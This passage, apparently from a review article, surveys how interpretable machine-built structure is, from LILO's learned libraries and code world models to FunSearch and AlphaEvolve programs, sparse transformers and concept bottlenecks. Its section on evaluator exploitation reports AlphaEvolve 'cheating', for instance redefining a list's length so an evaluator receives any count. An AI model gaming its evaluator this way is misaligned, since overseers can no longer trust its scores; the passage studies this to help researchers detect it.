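Unnamed functions made the language model worse in every domain. Naming them recovered about ten points in text editing, but the model still did better with no library. The full system, LILO, had the best average in every domain, but in two of them it beat the combination of language model and enumerative search by less than a point. Its lead in drawing was larger but uncertain, because its results there had a standard deviation of 22 points. The language models were from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones might use unfamiliar functions better.

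The functions were useful even without their names. When Grand and colleagues froze each library and ran a search with no language model, LILO's library solved 64% of the text-editing tasks, compared with 42% for DreamCoder's and 22% for the primitives alone.

### When a name is wrong

A name added afterwards can be wrong without changing what the program does, so testing the program won't catch the mistake. In LILO's drawing library, the documentation for one function described a length as doubling when it was constant. The language model documents functions in sequence, and it sometimes repeated a statement that was true of an earlier function but false of a later one. It also named two polygon-drawing functions after moving and rotating in a loop, which describes their code but not the shapes they draw.

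A name can also fit every example the language model was given and still mislead. LILO named one function `replace_consonant_with_substring`, but its code treats anything that isn't a vowel as a consonant, so it would presumably replace digits and hyphens too. A reader who relied on the name would predict the wrong output for such text, and tasks that used only ordinary words would not reveal this.

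A system may build a library of functions and rarely reuse them. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) studied LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two language-model systems for mathematics that were supposed to improve by building reusable tools. The systems hardly ever reused a function. Further experiments suggested that most of their improvement came from correcting errors and comparing several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about LEGO-Prover, whose lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. A person reading such a library would be misled about how the system solved its tasks.

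### Do people save the same parts?

Some evidence suggests that compression finds parts people would also choose. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), patterns that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs in a learned library, and the relationship was weaker for programs written without the library. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), description length was the measure that best matched people's preferences between two ways of reorganizing code. That study used only 19 problems, and its four judges co-wrote the paper.

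*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the parts people create with those found by program-synthesis systems. Sixty people built a series of black-and-white patterns by combining simple shapes. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" to reuse later, and 58 of them saved at least one. With helpers, people averaged about four steps per pattern, compared with about nine for programs that used only the original shapes and operations.

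In the first experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one. A program that compressed past solutions, as DreamCoder does, chose helpers that were about as useful for the whole series as the ones people chose.

The second experiment put the patterns in groups of four that shared a hidden part. Suppose the first pattern in a group combines the hidden part h with a square. The program scores each candidate helper by multiplying its size by the number of past solutions that contain it. Every new piece has occurred once, so the complete pattern scores higher than h because it is larger, even though the next three patterns need h. People's most common helpers compressed the whole series better than those of the program or of a language model, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting.

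Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose parts for the tasks they expect to face, while existing algorithms compress the tasks they have already solved. The comparison pooled the participants' most common helpers, which removes individual mistakes, so a typical person's library may have been worse. They also did not implement their explanation as a program that predicts future tasks and chooses helpers accordingly.

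Other differences come from how people work. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026) points out that most library-learning systems repeatedly re-solve all their tasks to evaluate a library, which people rarely have the chance to do. In *Learning abstract structure for drawing by efficient motor program induction* (2020), a model of how people draw was more accurate when it included both learned subroutines and the effort of moving the hand.

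### Parts that suit the solver

A part that makes sense to a reader may not be the one that helps a machine most. Zenkner and colleagues studied systems with two neural networks. A decomposer predicts the next intermediate result, called a subgoal, and a synthesizer writes one step of code to reach it. In the list example, the first subgoal should be [7, −1, 2, −2, −1].

The usual training method rewards the decomposer for imitating reference subgoals, but a subgoal that closely resembles the reference can still be useless. For example, the list [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches the reference in three of five positions, yet no available operation can produce it from [9, 1, 4, 0, 1], because the two 1s would have to become different numbers.

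Their method, Solver-Aware Decomposition, keeps the imitation and adds a reward based on how much probability the synthesizer gives to the correct next step of code. The synthesizer stays fixed throughout. They tested both methods on two sets of list-processing tasks, with five training runs for each:

| Tasks and training | Subgoal matches reference | Synthesizer writes the reference step | Whole tasks solved |
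|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder, imitation only | 79.2% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Deepcoder, solver-aware | 31.7% | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| Lambdabeam, imitation only | 69.9% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Lambdabeam, solver-aware | 33.7% | 61.9% | 64.9% |

Solver-aware training cut agreement with the reference subgoals by more than half but produced more correct code. On string-editing tasks that allow only one order of steps, both methods solved 94.1%. This supports the explanation that the benefit comes from choosing among possible decompositions.

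When Zenkner and colleagues gave the synthesizer the exact reference subgoals, it solved 94.7% of the Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either decomposer. But with solver-aware training, it solved some tasks that it did not solve with the reference subgoals, nearly always with a different program.

In at least 55% of Deepcoder steps, the decomposer's subgoal was not what the code actually produced, which is worrying for anyone who reads the subgoals as a plan. The synthesizer wrote the reference step of code 87.2% of the time, and that code produces the reference subgoal by definition, but the decomposer's subgoal matched the reference only 31.7% of the time. The system never checks the subgoal against the code's output, so a false subgoal can still work as a hint to the synthesizer.

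Removing the imitation entirely made even fewer subgoals match the reference. Only 2–9% matched during training, and the system solved fewer than 20% of new tasks. Some resemblance to the reference therefore helped the system too. The references came from automatically generated programs, so the study doesn't measure whether people would have preferred them. It does show that a subgoal's usefulness to a solver is poor evidence that it is true, so readers should check the code instead.

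### Programs that predict an environment

A program can also predict how an environment will respond to an action, which lets a planner test actions before taking them. Researchers call such a program a code world model. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that stores what it learns about its environment in such a program, where people can inspect each revision. A correct program also avoids accumulating errors. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), verified programs made no mistakes over 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step directly made its first mistake after an average of 2.3 steps.

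Getting a correct program is the difficult part. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game and records of five matches. The model wrote code for the legal moves and their effects, then revised the code until it reproduced the records or the model ran out of attempts. The researchers tested the code on 10,000 moves from new matches between random and skilled players.

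The method learned correct models of all five games in which players can see everything. In four of the five games with hidden information, it predicted at least 98% of new moves correctly. The exception was gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. The paper gives its accuracy as 75% in one place and 79% in another. Inferring the hidden information was harder, especially when the records left it out. In a bargaining game, the inference code passed every training test but only 67% of the new tests.

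Dividing a world model into parts makes it possible to test each part. *PoE-World* (2025) combines many small programs instead of searching for one large one. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to a survival game with random events. Each of its small programs, called laws, has a condition and an effect, such as how a zombie moves when it is near the player. In tests of 23 game mechanics, the model ranked the true next state higher than a PoE-World baseline did on 16 of them. This doesn't show that the laws behind those predictions were correct. Several laws can also contribute to one prediction with different weights, so a person can't always understand the prediction by reading one law.

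Physical environments are harder to describe in code. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) reports that planning with learned code succeeded 69.0% of the time on average, 23.5 percentage points more than the best earlier code-based method. The largest remaining errors involved pushing objects, where contact matters.

A highly accurate model can still contain an important mistake. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied a board game with a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A model without the rule could pass a test on random games with 100% accuracy. It was also at least 98% accurate on the positions its planner considered, yet it won 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for the correct model.

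If a rule appears in a fraction r of random games, a test of N games misses it with probability (1 − r)^N. For the tiebreak rule, that is about 36% with 40 games and 0.6% with 200. A 200-game test has a 98% chance of missing a rule that appears in one game in 10,000. More examples didn't solve the problem when the written rules left out the tiebreak, because the language models implemented the rules they were given but failed to infer the missing one.

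Choosing better tests worked in another game, which Aguilar Martín designed so that random play almost never reached the faulty part of the model. The model passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one random game with a skilled player's game exposed four errors.

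## Can people understand the programs that language models evolve?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs with a language model in place of the random mutations of older genetic programming. Google DeepMind researchers published FunSearch in the journal *Nature* in December 2023, and AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. Both systems repeat the same loop:

1. The system selects some high-scoring programs from its population and puts them in a prompt.
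2. The language model writes a modified version.
3. An evaluator, which the user supplies, runs the new program and scores the result.
4. The system adds good programs to the population, so they can appear in later prompts.

The user also supplies a simple starting program. AlphaEvolve can change that program but not the evaluator.

Suppose a mathematician wants a graph with 50 vertices and as many edges as possible, but with no triangles and no loops of four edges. An ordinary search would add and remove edges, while FunSearch changes a program that builds the graph. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can help because searching among programs favours orderly solutions. The best graph for this problem has a short description in code, while many mediocre graphs probably have none.

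The FunSearch team wrote that its programs "tend to be interpretable", and more so than raw solutions. The comparison with raw solutions is a modest claim, since a short program that builds a graph is easier to study than a list of the graph's edges. But FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines.

### What mathematicians learned from evolved programs

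Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They used it in two ways, which differ in how much the programs reveal.

In search mode, each program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. Several specialized programs, run one after another, may have produced the final object. Georgiev and colleagues say people can't easily interpret these programs but can still study the object.

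In generalizer mode, one program must build a good object for every size of the problem, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. Storing one good answer isn't enough, so the program has to contain some general pattern. When the researchers wanted interpretable programs, they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes, and they found that this encouraged more fundamental ideas.

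One of their problems concerns Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid-like space. Every point in the space must lie on a line whose other points are all in the set, and the goal is to make the set as small as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a promising set from complicated surfaces, which another AI system, Deep Think, had trouble analysing. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces and added ideas from probability. Their version was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best known construction, and it became the basis of a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of the authors.

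For the related problem of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. Deep Think derived a formula for its size and a proof, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, a proof-checking language. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They also found that the construction closely resembled one already in the literature, which they had not given to AlphaEvolve.

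In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) describes a case where the insight came from the program itself. The problem is to find the largest hypercube in a network of all the orderings of n objects, where two orderings are connected if swapping two objects turns one into the other. With four objects, choosing independently whether to swap the first two and whether to swap the last two gives four orderings connected in a square, a hypercube of dimension 2. The same network also contains a hypercube of dimension 4, which is much harder to see.

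Williamson's team scored each program by the average dimension of the hypercubes it built for n from 10 to 50. AlphaEvolve found a very good program overnight, but the mathematicians didn't understand why it worked. They spent several days "decompiling" it into a construction they could explain. The construction gives a hypercube whose dimension grows like n log n, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

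These cases suggest that an evolved program can lead to understanding, at least for experts who have days to study it. But they are successes that the researchers chose to describe, so they don't show how often this happens. Williamson adds that AlphaEvolve does worse on many other problems.

### A bin-packing program that people can simplify

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined two programs from FunSearch to test the claim that they are interpretable. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. First fit chooses the first bin with room, and worst fit chooses the emptiest bin already in use.

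The program that Herrmann and Pallez call c12 is for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are equally likely to be any whole number from 20 to 100. It scores each bin by the space that would remain after adding the item, then chooses the bin with the highest score:

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
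| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves 50 units free in it. Some bin therefore always scores at least 0.99, so c12 never chooses a bin that would have 8 to 21 units left. The differences among the scores 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 have no effect, and a programmer could delete five of the program's eleven branches without changing any decision.

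The remaining logic is nearly a rule with two thresholds. If the item would leave at most 7 units in some bin, it goes in the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise, it goes in the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. Herrmann and Pallez tested this simplified rule on 1,000 sets of 500 items. It used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of the sets and differed by one bin in the rest. On average, both used about 2% fewer bins than best fit.

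The rule works because no item is smaller than 20. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and a bin has 75 units free. Best fit might put the item there and leave 15 units that no later item could use. The two-threshold rule saves the bin for an item that fits more tightly, such as one of size 72. This helps only if enough items are still to come. With fewer than 90 items, c12 did worse than best fit on average.

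### A readable program that people can't predict

The other program, c14, is for bins of capacity 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that here produces few very small items. It is only a few lines long. If s is the size of the item and b is the free space in a bin, c14 starts with

(b − 100)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.

It then makes the score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Finally, it takes each bin's score and subtracts the score of the bin before it in the list.

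The last step makes the choice depend on the order of the bins. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives and there are three bins, with 30, 50 and 100 units free. Before the last step, their scores are about −247, −132 and −26. The table shows what the subtraction does to the scores in two different orders:

| Free space, in list order | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 100 | −247, 116, 105 | the bin with 50 free |
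| 50, 30, 100 | −132, −116, 221 | the empty bin |

A person can follow every step of this calculation, so c14 is readable. But the code doesn't show what the program tends to do over thousands of items, or why it should beat best fit.

Herrmann and Pallez ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each choice with the one worst fit would have made. When both used a bin that already held something, they usually chose the same one. The main difference was that c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit would have left less than about 20 units of space in an old one. In practice, c14 fills a bin exactly if it can. Otherwise, it roughly follows worst fit among the bins that would still have more than about 20 units free, and opens a new bin if there are none.

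The threshold, which Herrmann and Pallez elsewhere give as 21, appears nowhere in the code. They found it only after several unsuccessful attempts and say that their analysis was no different from studying a black box. Their summary is still approximate. In the example above, following it would mean choosing the bin with 50 units free in either order, while c14's choice depends on the order.

### The simpler replacement

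Herrmann and Pallez turned what they had learned into a general rule with two numbers, a and b:

- If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, use the tightest fit.
- Otherwise, consider only bins that would have at least about b units left, and choose among them by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
- If there are no such bins, open a new one.

For the uniform sizes, the rule with a = 5, b = 24 and first fit used on average 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 2.71% fewer than best fit. For the Weibull sizes, the rule with a = 1, b = 21 and worst fit used 0.12% fewer than c14 and 3.39% fewer than best fit. It also beat a program from a later system that evolves code together with descriptions of it, by 0.15%. The advantage over c14 is tiny, about one bin in 800, but the rule is also simpler, and it is clear why it works.

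Herrmann and Pallez tuned the rule's two numbers, a and b, for several other uniform and Weibull distributions in a few minutes on a laptop, and the rule beat the evolved programs on all of them. This comparison favours their rule, because they chose a and b separately for each distribution while c12 and c14 stayed fixed. With a and b fixed, their rule is as specialized as the evolved programs.

The rule also works well only when there are many items and few of them are small. When only a few items arrive, it can use up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary, where c is the capacity. With c = 100 and b = 21, that is up to about 27% too many. The researchers tried only a limited set of distributions and don't present the results as a systematic survey.

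FunSearch arguably worked as its creators intended, since researchers inspected its programs and found a better rule. Herrmann and Pallez concede that their study seems to support this process, and that it probably helped to know in advance that something could beat best fit. The FunSearch team had already noticed that several of the programs used the fullest bins only when the fit was very tight.

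The reply is convincing for c12, because people can read both thresholds in its code. It is less convincing for c14, which helped mainly by showing that a better rule existed and by giving the researchers something to experiment on. An unreadable neural network with the same behaviour could have done both.

### Programs that model how people and AI systems play

Researchers can also evolve programs to explain behaviour they have observed. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to model players of repeated rock-paper-scissors. They reused data from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices against 15 bots. Most people played a single game of 300 rounds. Seven bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, and the other eight were designed to exploit patterns in the player's moves.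 The researchers then had four language models play the same bots.

Each evolved program receives the latest moves and the result, updates its memory, and gives a probability for each possible next move. It can have up to ten adjustable numbers, which an ordinary numerical method fits to the data. AlphaEvolve selected programs for accurate predictions and low Halstead effort, a software-engineering estimate of how hard code is to understand.

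Halstead effort depends on counts of operators, such as + and ×, and operands, such as variables and numbers. Let N₁ and N₂ be the total numbers of operators and operands, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of different ones. The effort is

(N₁ + N₂) · log₂(n₁ + n₂) · (n₁/2) · (N₂/n₂).

For example, x·y + x has two distinct operators and three operands, two of them distinct. Its effort is 5 × 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 15. The measure penalizes long and varied code, but it doesn't depend on what the code means, so giving every variable a misleading name would not change the score.

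The most accurate programs predicted people's choices about as well as a recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences. They predicted Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 better than the network did, although the researchers tried networks with only 8 or 16 hidden units. They also predicted every player better than a standard type of model from behavioural game theory. Many simpler programs were nearly as accurate, so for each player, Wang and colleagues studied the simplest program on the Pareto front that scored within 0.005 of the best.

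All these programs learn the value of each move from past results and model the opponent. The program for people tracks only how often the opponent has recently played each move. The Gemini programs track which move tends to follow which, and the GPT 5.1 program uses the previous two moves. Against a bot that usually cycles from rock to paper to scissors, overall frequencies don't help because each is about a third, but tracking which move follows rock reveals the pattern.

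Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did because they modelled the opponent in more detail. The researchers caution that the programs are only hypotheses about how the players choose. The code shows exactly what each program does, but the player may choose in a different way. The program for human players describes average behaviour, so individuals may play differently.

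The same ideas appeared in many of the accurate programs, which is some evidence that they matter. But one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all the programs, with instructions to act as an expert in fields including game theory and reinforcement learning. Learned values and opponent models are familiar ideas in those fields, so they may have appeared often partly because of the model that wrote the programs.

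Even a short program can differ from its description. The paper describes one feature of the human program as a tendency to repeat the player's last move, but the published code seems to give the bonus to the move before that. When the program predicts round 11, the variable `last_agent_choice_one_hot` still holds the move from round 9, because the code stores the move from round 10 under another name. A reader can find this by tracing the code, but would probably miss it by trusting the variable's name.

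Comments can be misleading too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. An early program was simple, but later ones had complicated extra parts and comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The researchers think this was probably because a prompt asked for a crazy idea nobody else would think of. The evolved programs also improved less on test data than their scores during the search suggested.

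### Programs that exploit the evaluator

AlphaEvolve improves whatever the evaluator measures, which may not be what the user wants. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose when an evaluator checked a general condition at only a limited number of points. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at all these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes arose when evaluators used cheap language models, whose answers were unreliable.

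*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Shortcuts were common. AlphaEvolve could not change the evaluator, but it could control the objects that the evaluator measured. In one case, the evolved program created a new type of list and redefined its length, so an evaluator that counted the list's items by reading its length could receive any number the program set.

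Before each experiment started, a separate AI system checked it for known loopholes. The system caught many common ones, but others still emerged during the search. One mathematician said that when the search seemed to be going well, it was often "cheating".

Fixing an evaluator can take longer than any other part of a project. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry. They spent most of their time revising the set-up, including the scoring, until it matched their mathematical goal.

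Explicit code should make shortcuts easier to find, because anyone who reads the right line can see a redefined length. But the programs in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues were often more than 1,000 lines long, and the mathematicians rarely worked through them. They judged progress mostly from score charts, the mathematical objects the programs built, and pictures of those objects. This is reasonable when the goal is an object that someone can check separately, such as a set of points, but it would not be enough if people planned to use the program itself on new inputs.

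### Tools for following a long run

An AlphaEvolve experiment can run for days and produce tens of thousands of programs. Bäuerle and colleagues built a dashboard that shows how the scores have changed, which programs descended from which, and what the best ones built. It can also summarize each program's approach. The summaries were vague, but they helped mathematicians decide which programs to examine more closely.

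Liang, He and colleagues (2026) present *EvoMaestro*, a tool that also lets people intervene during the search. They first interviewed eight engineers and researchers, who felt overwhelmed by the code and scores in an existing interface but still couldn't tell what ideas the programs implemented. EvoMaestro draws the whole population as a circular family tree and highlights programs that score at least 15% higher than their parents. A chat assistant explains code and attaches notes to particular lines. Users can suggest a change, merge two programs, or prevent a program from having descendants.

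By default, EvoMaestro measures the similarity of programs using the language model's reasoning and its description of each change, not the code. This makes it easier to see which programs share an idea. But if a description is wrong, the program may appear among others that work differently. Users can switch to comparing the code.

In a seven-day demonstration, one of the paper's authors used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours to improve a program that routes traffic in a computing cluster. The author noticed that the leading programs ran for at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and suggested that the best one keep searching until just before the limit. Its score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the original program with another that used a complementary method gave 45,000, and the best score eventually reached 45,800. The idea of searching longer came from measured running times, so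 it didn't depend on a generated explanation being correct. The longer search and the merge each improved the score by far less than the 15% needed for highlighting.

Liang and colleagues also had 12 people use both EvoMaestro and the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their understanding of the search at 6.2 on average with EvoMaestro and 4.7 with ShinkaEvolve's interface. They also found the work less mentally demanding, less rushed and less frustrating with EvoMaestro, but their ratings of effort did not differ. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the programs, and the paper doesn't report how accurately they described them.

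The difference matters because participants rated the chat assistant highest, and Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations may be plausible but wrong. Users can check an explanation against the code, but they may miss errors in subjects they don't know well. The comparison also used populations of only 50 programs, and the demonstration produced about 200. Liang and colleagues say that populations of thousands may need a different display, such as one that collapses branches of the family tree.

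## Can neural networks be trained or converted into explicit structure?

A person can at least read an evolved program line by line. Developers build the most capable AI systems by training neural networks, which produces only weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

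Each neuron in a network computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. A network would be easier to understand if each neuron stood for one concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several neurons.

Developers can train a network under constraints that force it to have a simpler structure, or convert an ordinary network after training. In both cases, the structure may look sensible without being faithful to the network. Reproducing the network's outputs from the structure alone is better evidence of faithfulness. An intervention test is usually more demanding, because it changes part of the network and checks whether the outputs change as the structure predicts.

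### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code so that most of their weights ended up at zero. At each training step, their method keeps the largest weights in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and fewer as training continues. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

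The researchers then looked for circuits, small parts of the network that each perform one task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task. A node is a neuron or a channel that carries information between layers. The algorithm ablated every other node by fixing its activation at its average over the training data. The circuit's loss could be at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

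At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The researchers also ablated only the circuit, which severely damaged performance. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers for each piece of text. One is positive at any quotation mark, and the other is positive at double marks and negative at single ones. A later part of the network uses the first number to find the opening mark and the second to identify its type.

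Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 in ten pieces of text but only 0.05 in forty, which is less than one bracket gives in ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and would mistake a flat list for a nested one if a comment before it contained unmatched brackets. The model made both mistakes, and similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists. These results are strong evidence for the circuit, because the predicted behaviour was surprising and the inputs were new.

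But Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks in this detail, chose circuits that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, which would rule them out as the most capable systems.

Making the models larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made them more capable and their circuits smaller. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes this as a challenge.

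A sparse model might also help explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

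Another way to avoid training from scratch is to simplify an existing model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) removes connections from a trained model's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. The resulting circuits used up to four times fewer heads and up to about a hundred times fewer connections.

### When a pruned circuit misdescribes the model

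In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked sensible, but several tests suggested that these circuits did not describe the full models.

One test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The algorithm can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model almost certainly never learned.

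In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit could succeed on these by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first person's gender. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that got almost all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

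Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit. A reader who inspected only the circuit would give that node the wrong label.

A reader of the post suggested that this happens because an algorithm that can ablate many nodes at once can choose a set whose effects cancel, leaving the required answer. The reader proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly unnecessary nodes to restore. If the circuit is faithful, restoring them should make little difference.

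These results show that a small, readable circuit can perform a task well and still misrepresent the model. They don't refute the bracket circuit, which predicted mistakes in the full model. Drori ablated nodes by setting them to zero, and acknowledges that using their average values might have given larger but more faithful circuits.

### Explaining single weights and neurons

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the weight may have other roles elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for rules that hold across all the text a model normally handles. They removed one weight at a time and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from".

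To test a rule, the researchers first kept the weight only where the rule applied. This had to prevent at least 75% of the damage caused by removing the weight completely. They then kept the weight only where the rule did not apply, which had to prevent no more than 25% of that damage. The rule also had to work reliably on ten new samples of text.

In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the nonzero weights had a reliable rule describing when they matter. The share was 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in its dense counterpart, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. Sparse training helped, but most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. Some of them may have roles that the rules could not express, because the rules looked only at nearby words. Even a correct rule does not describe what a weight computes.

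Limiting the number of active neurons is another way to force structure. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories. The constrained part of each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted stories equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model.

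The researchers also ran intervention tests. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons gave "eat" 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. Ablating those neurons in the full model cut the probability of "eat" to 20% of its original value. Forcing a neuron associated with hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

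### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model has units whose meanings are chosen in advance. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains, one part of the model scores a set of named concepts, and another predicts the answer from those scores. A bird classifier might score wing colour and beak shape, then use them to predict the species. A person could then see which concepts led to the prediction and correct any wrong scores.

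The explanation can fail because of concept leakage, which occurs when a concept's score carries information about something else. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that predicts whether a person in a photo is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women, and half of each are young. Knowing whether someone is young then reveals nothing about their sex. But a model could give these scores for "young":

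| | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Women | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept appears perfectly accurate. But the exact score also reveals whether the person is a man or a woman. The true concept has 0 bits of mutual information with the person's sex, while the score has 1 bit.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a concept's score carrying more information about the answer than the true concept does. Scores can also carry extra information about other concepts.

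*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both kinds of leakage in four designs, with one training run of each. A score of zero means no leakage:

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
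| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model's leakage score is close to zero because the model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The low score makes the model seem the best, but its concept scores don't explain its predictions, even though they may be clean. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to make predictions.

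The measurements are also uncertain. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure on artificial data under controlled conditions. It detected the expected trends, but its stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate the information.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to pass on only a 0 or a 1 for each concept. In the example above, this would remove all the leakage. But the named concepts may not contain everything the model needs. Some designs let extra information from the input bypass the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage* notes that removing this route can make predictions much less accurate.

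### Networks made of curves

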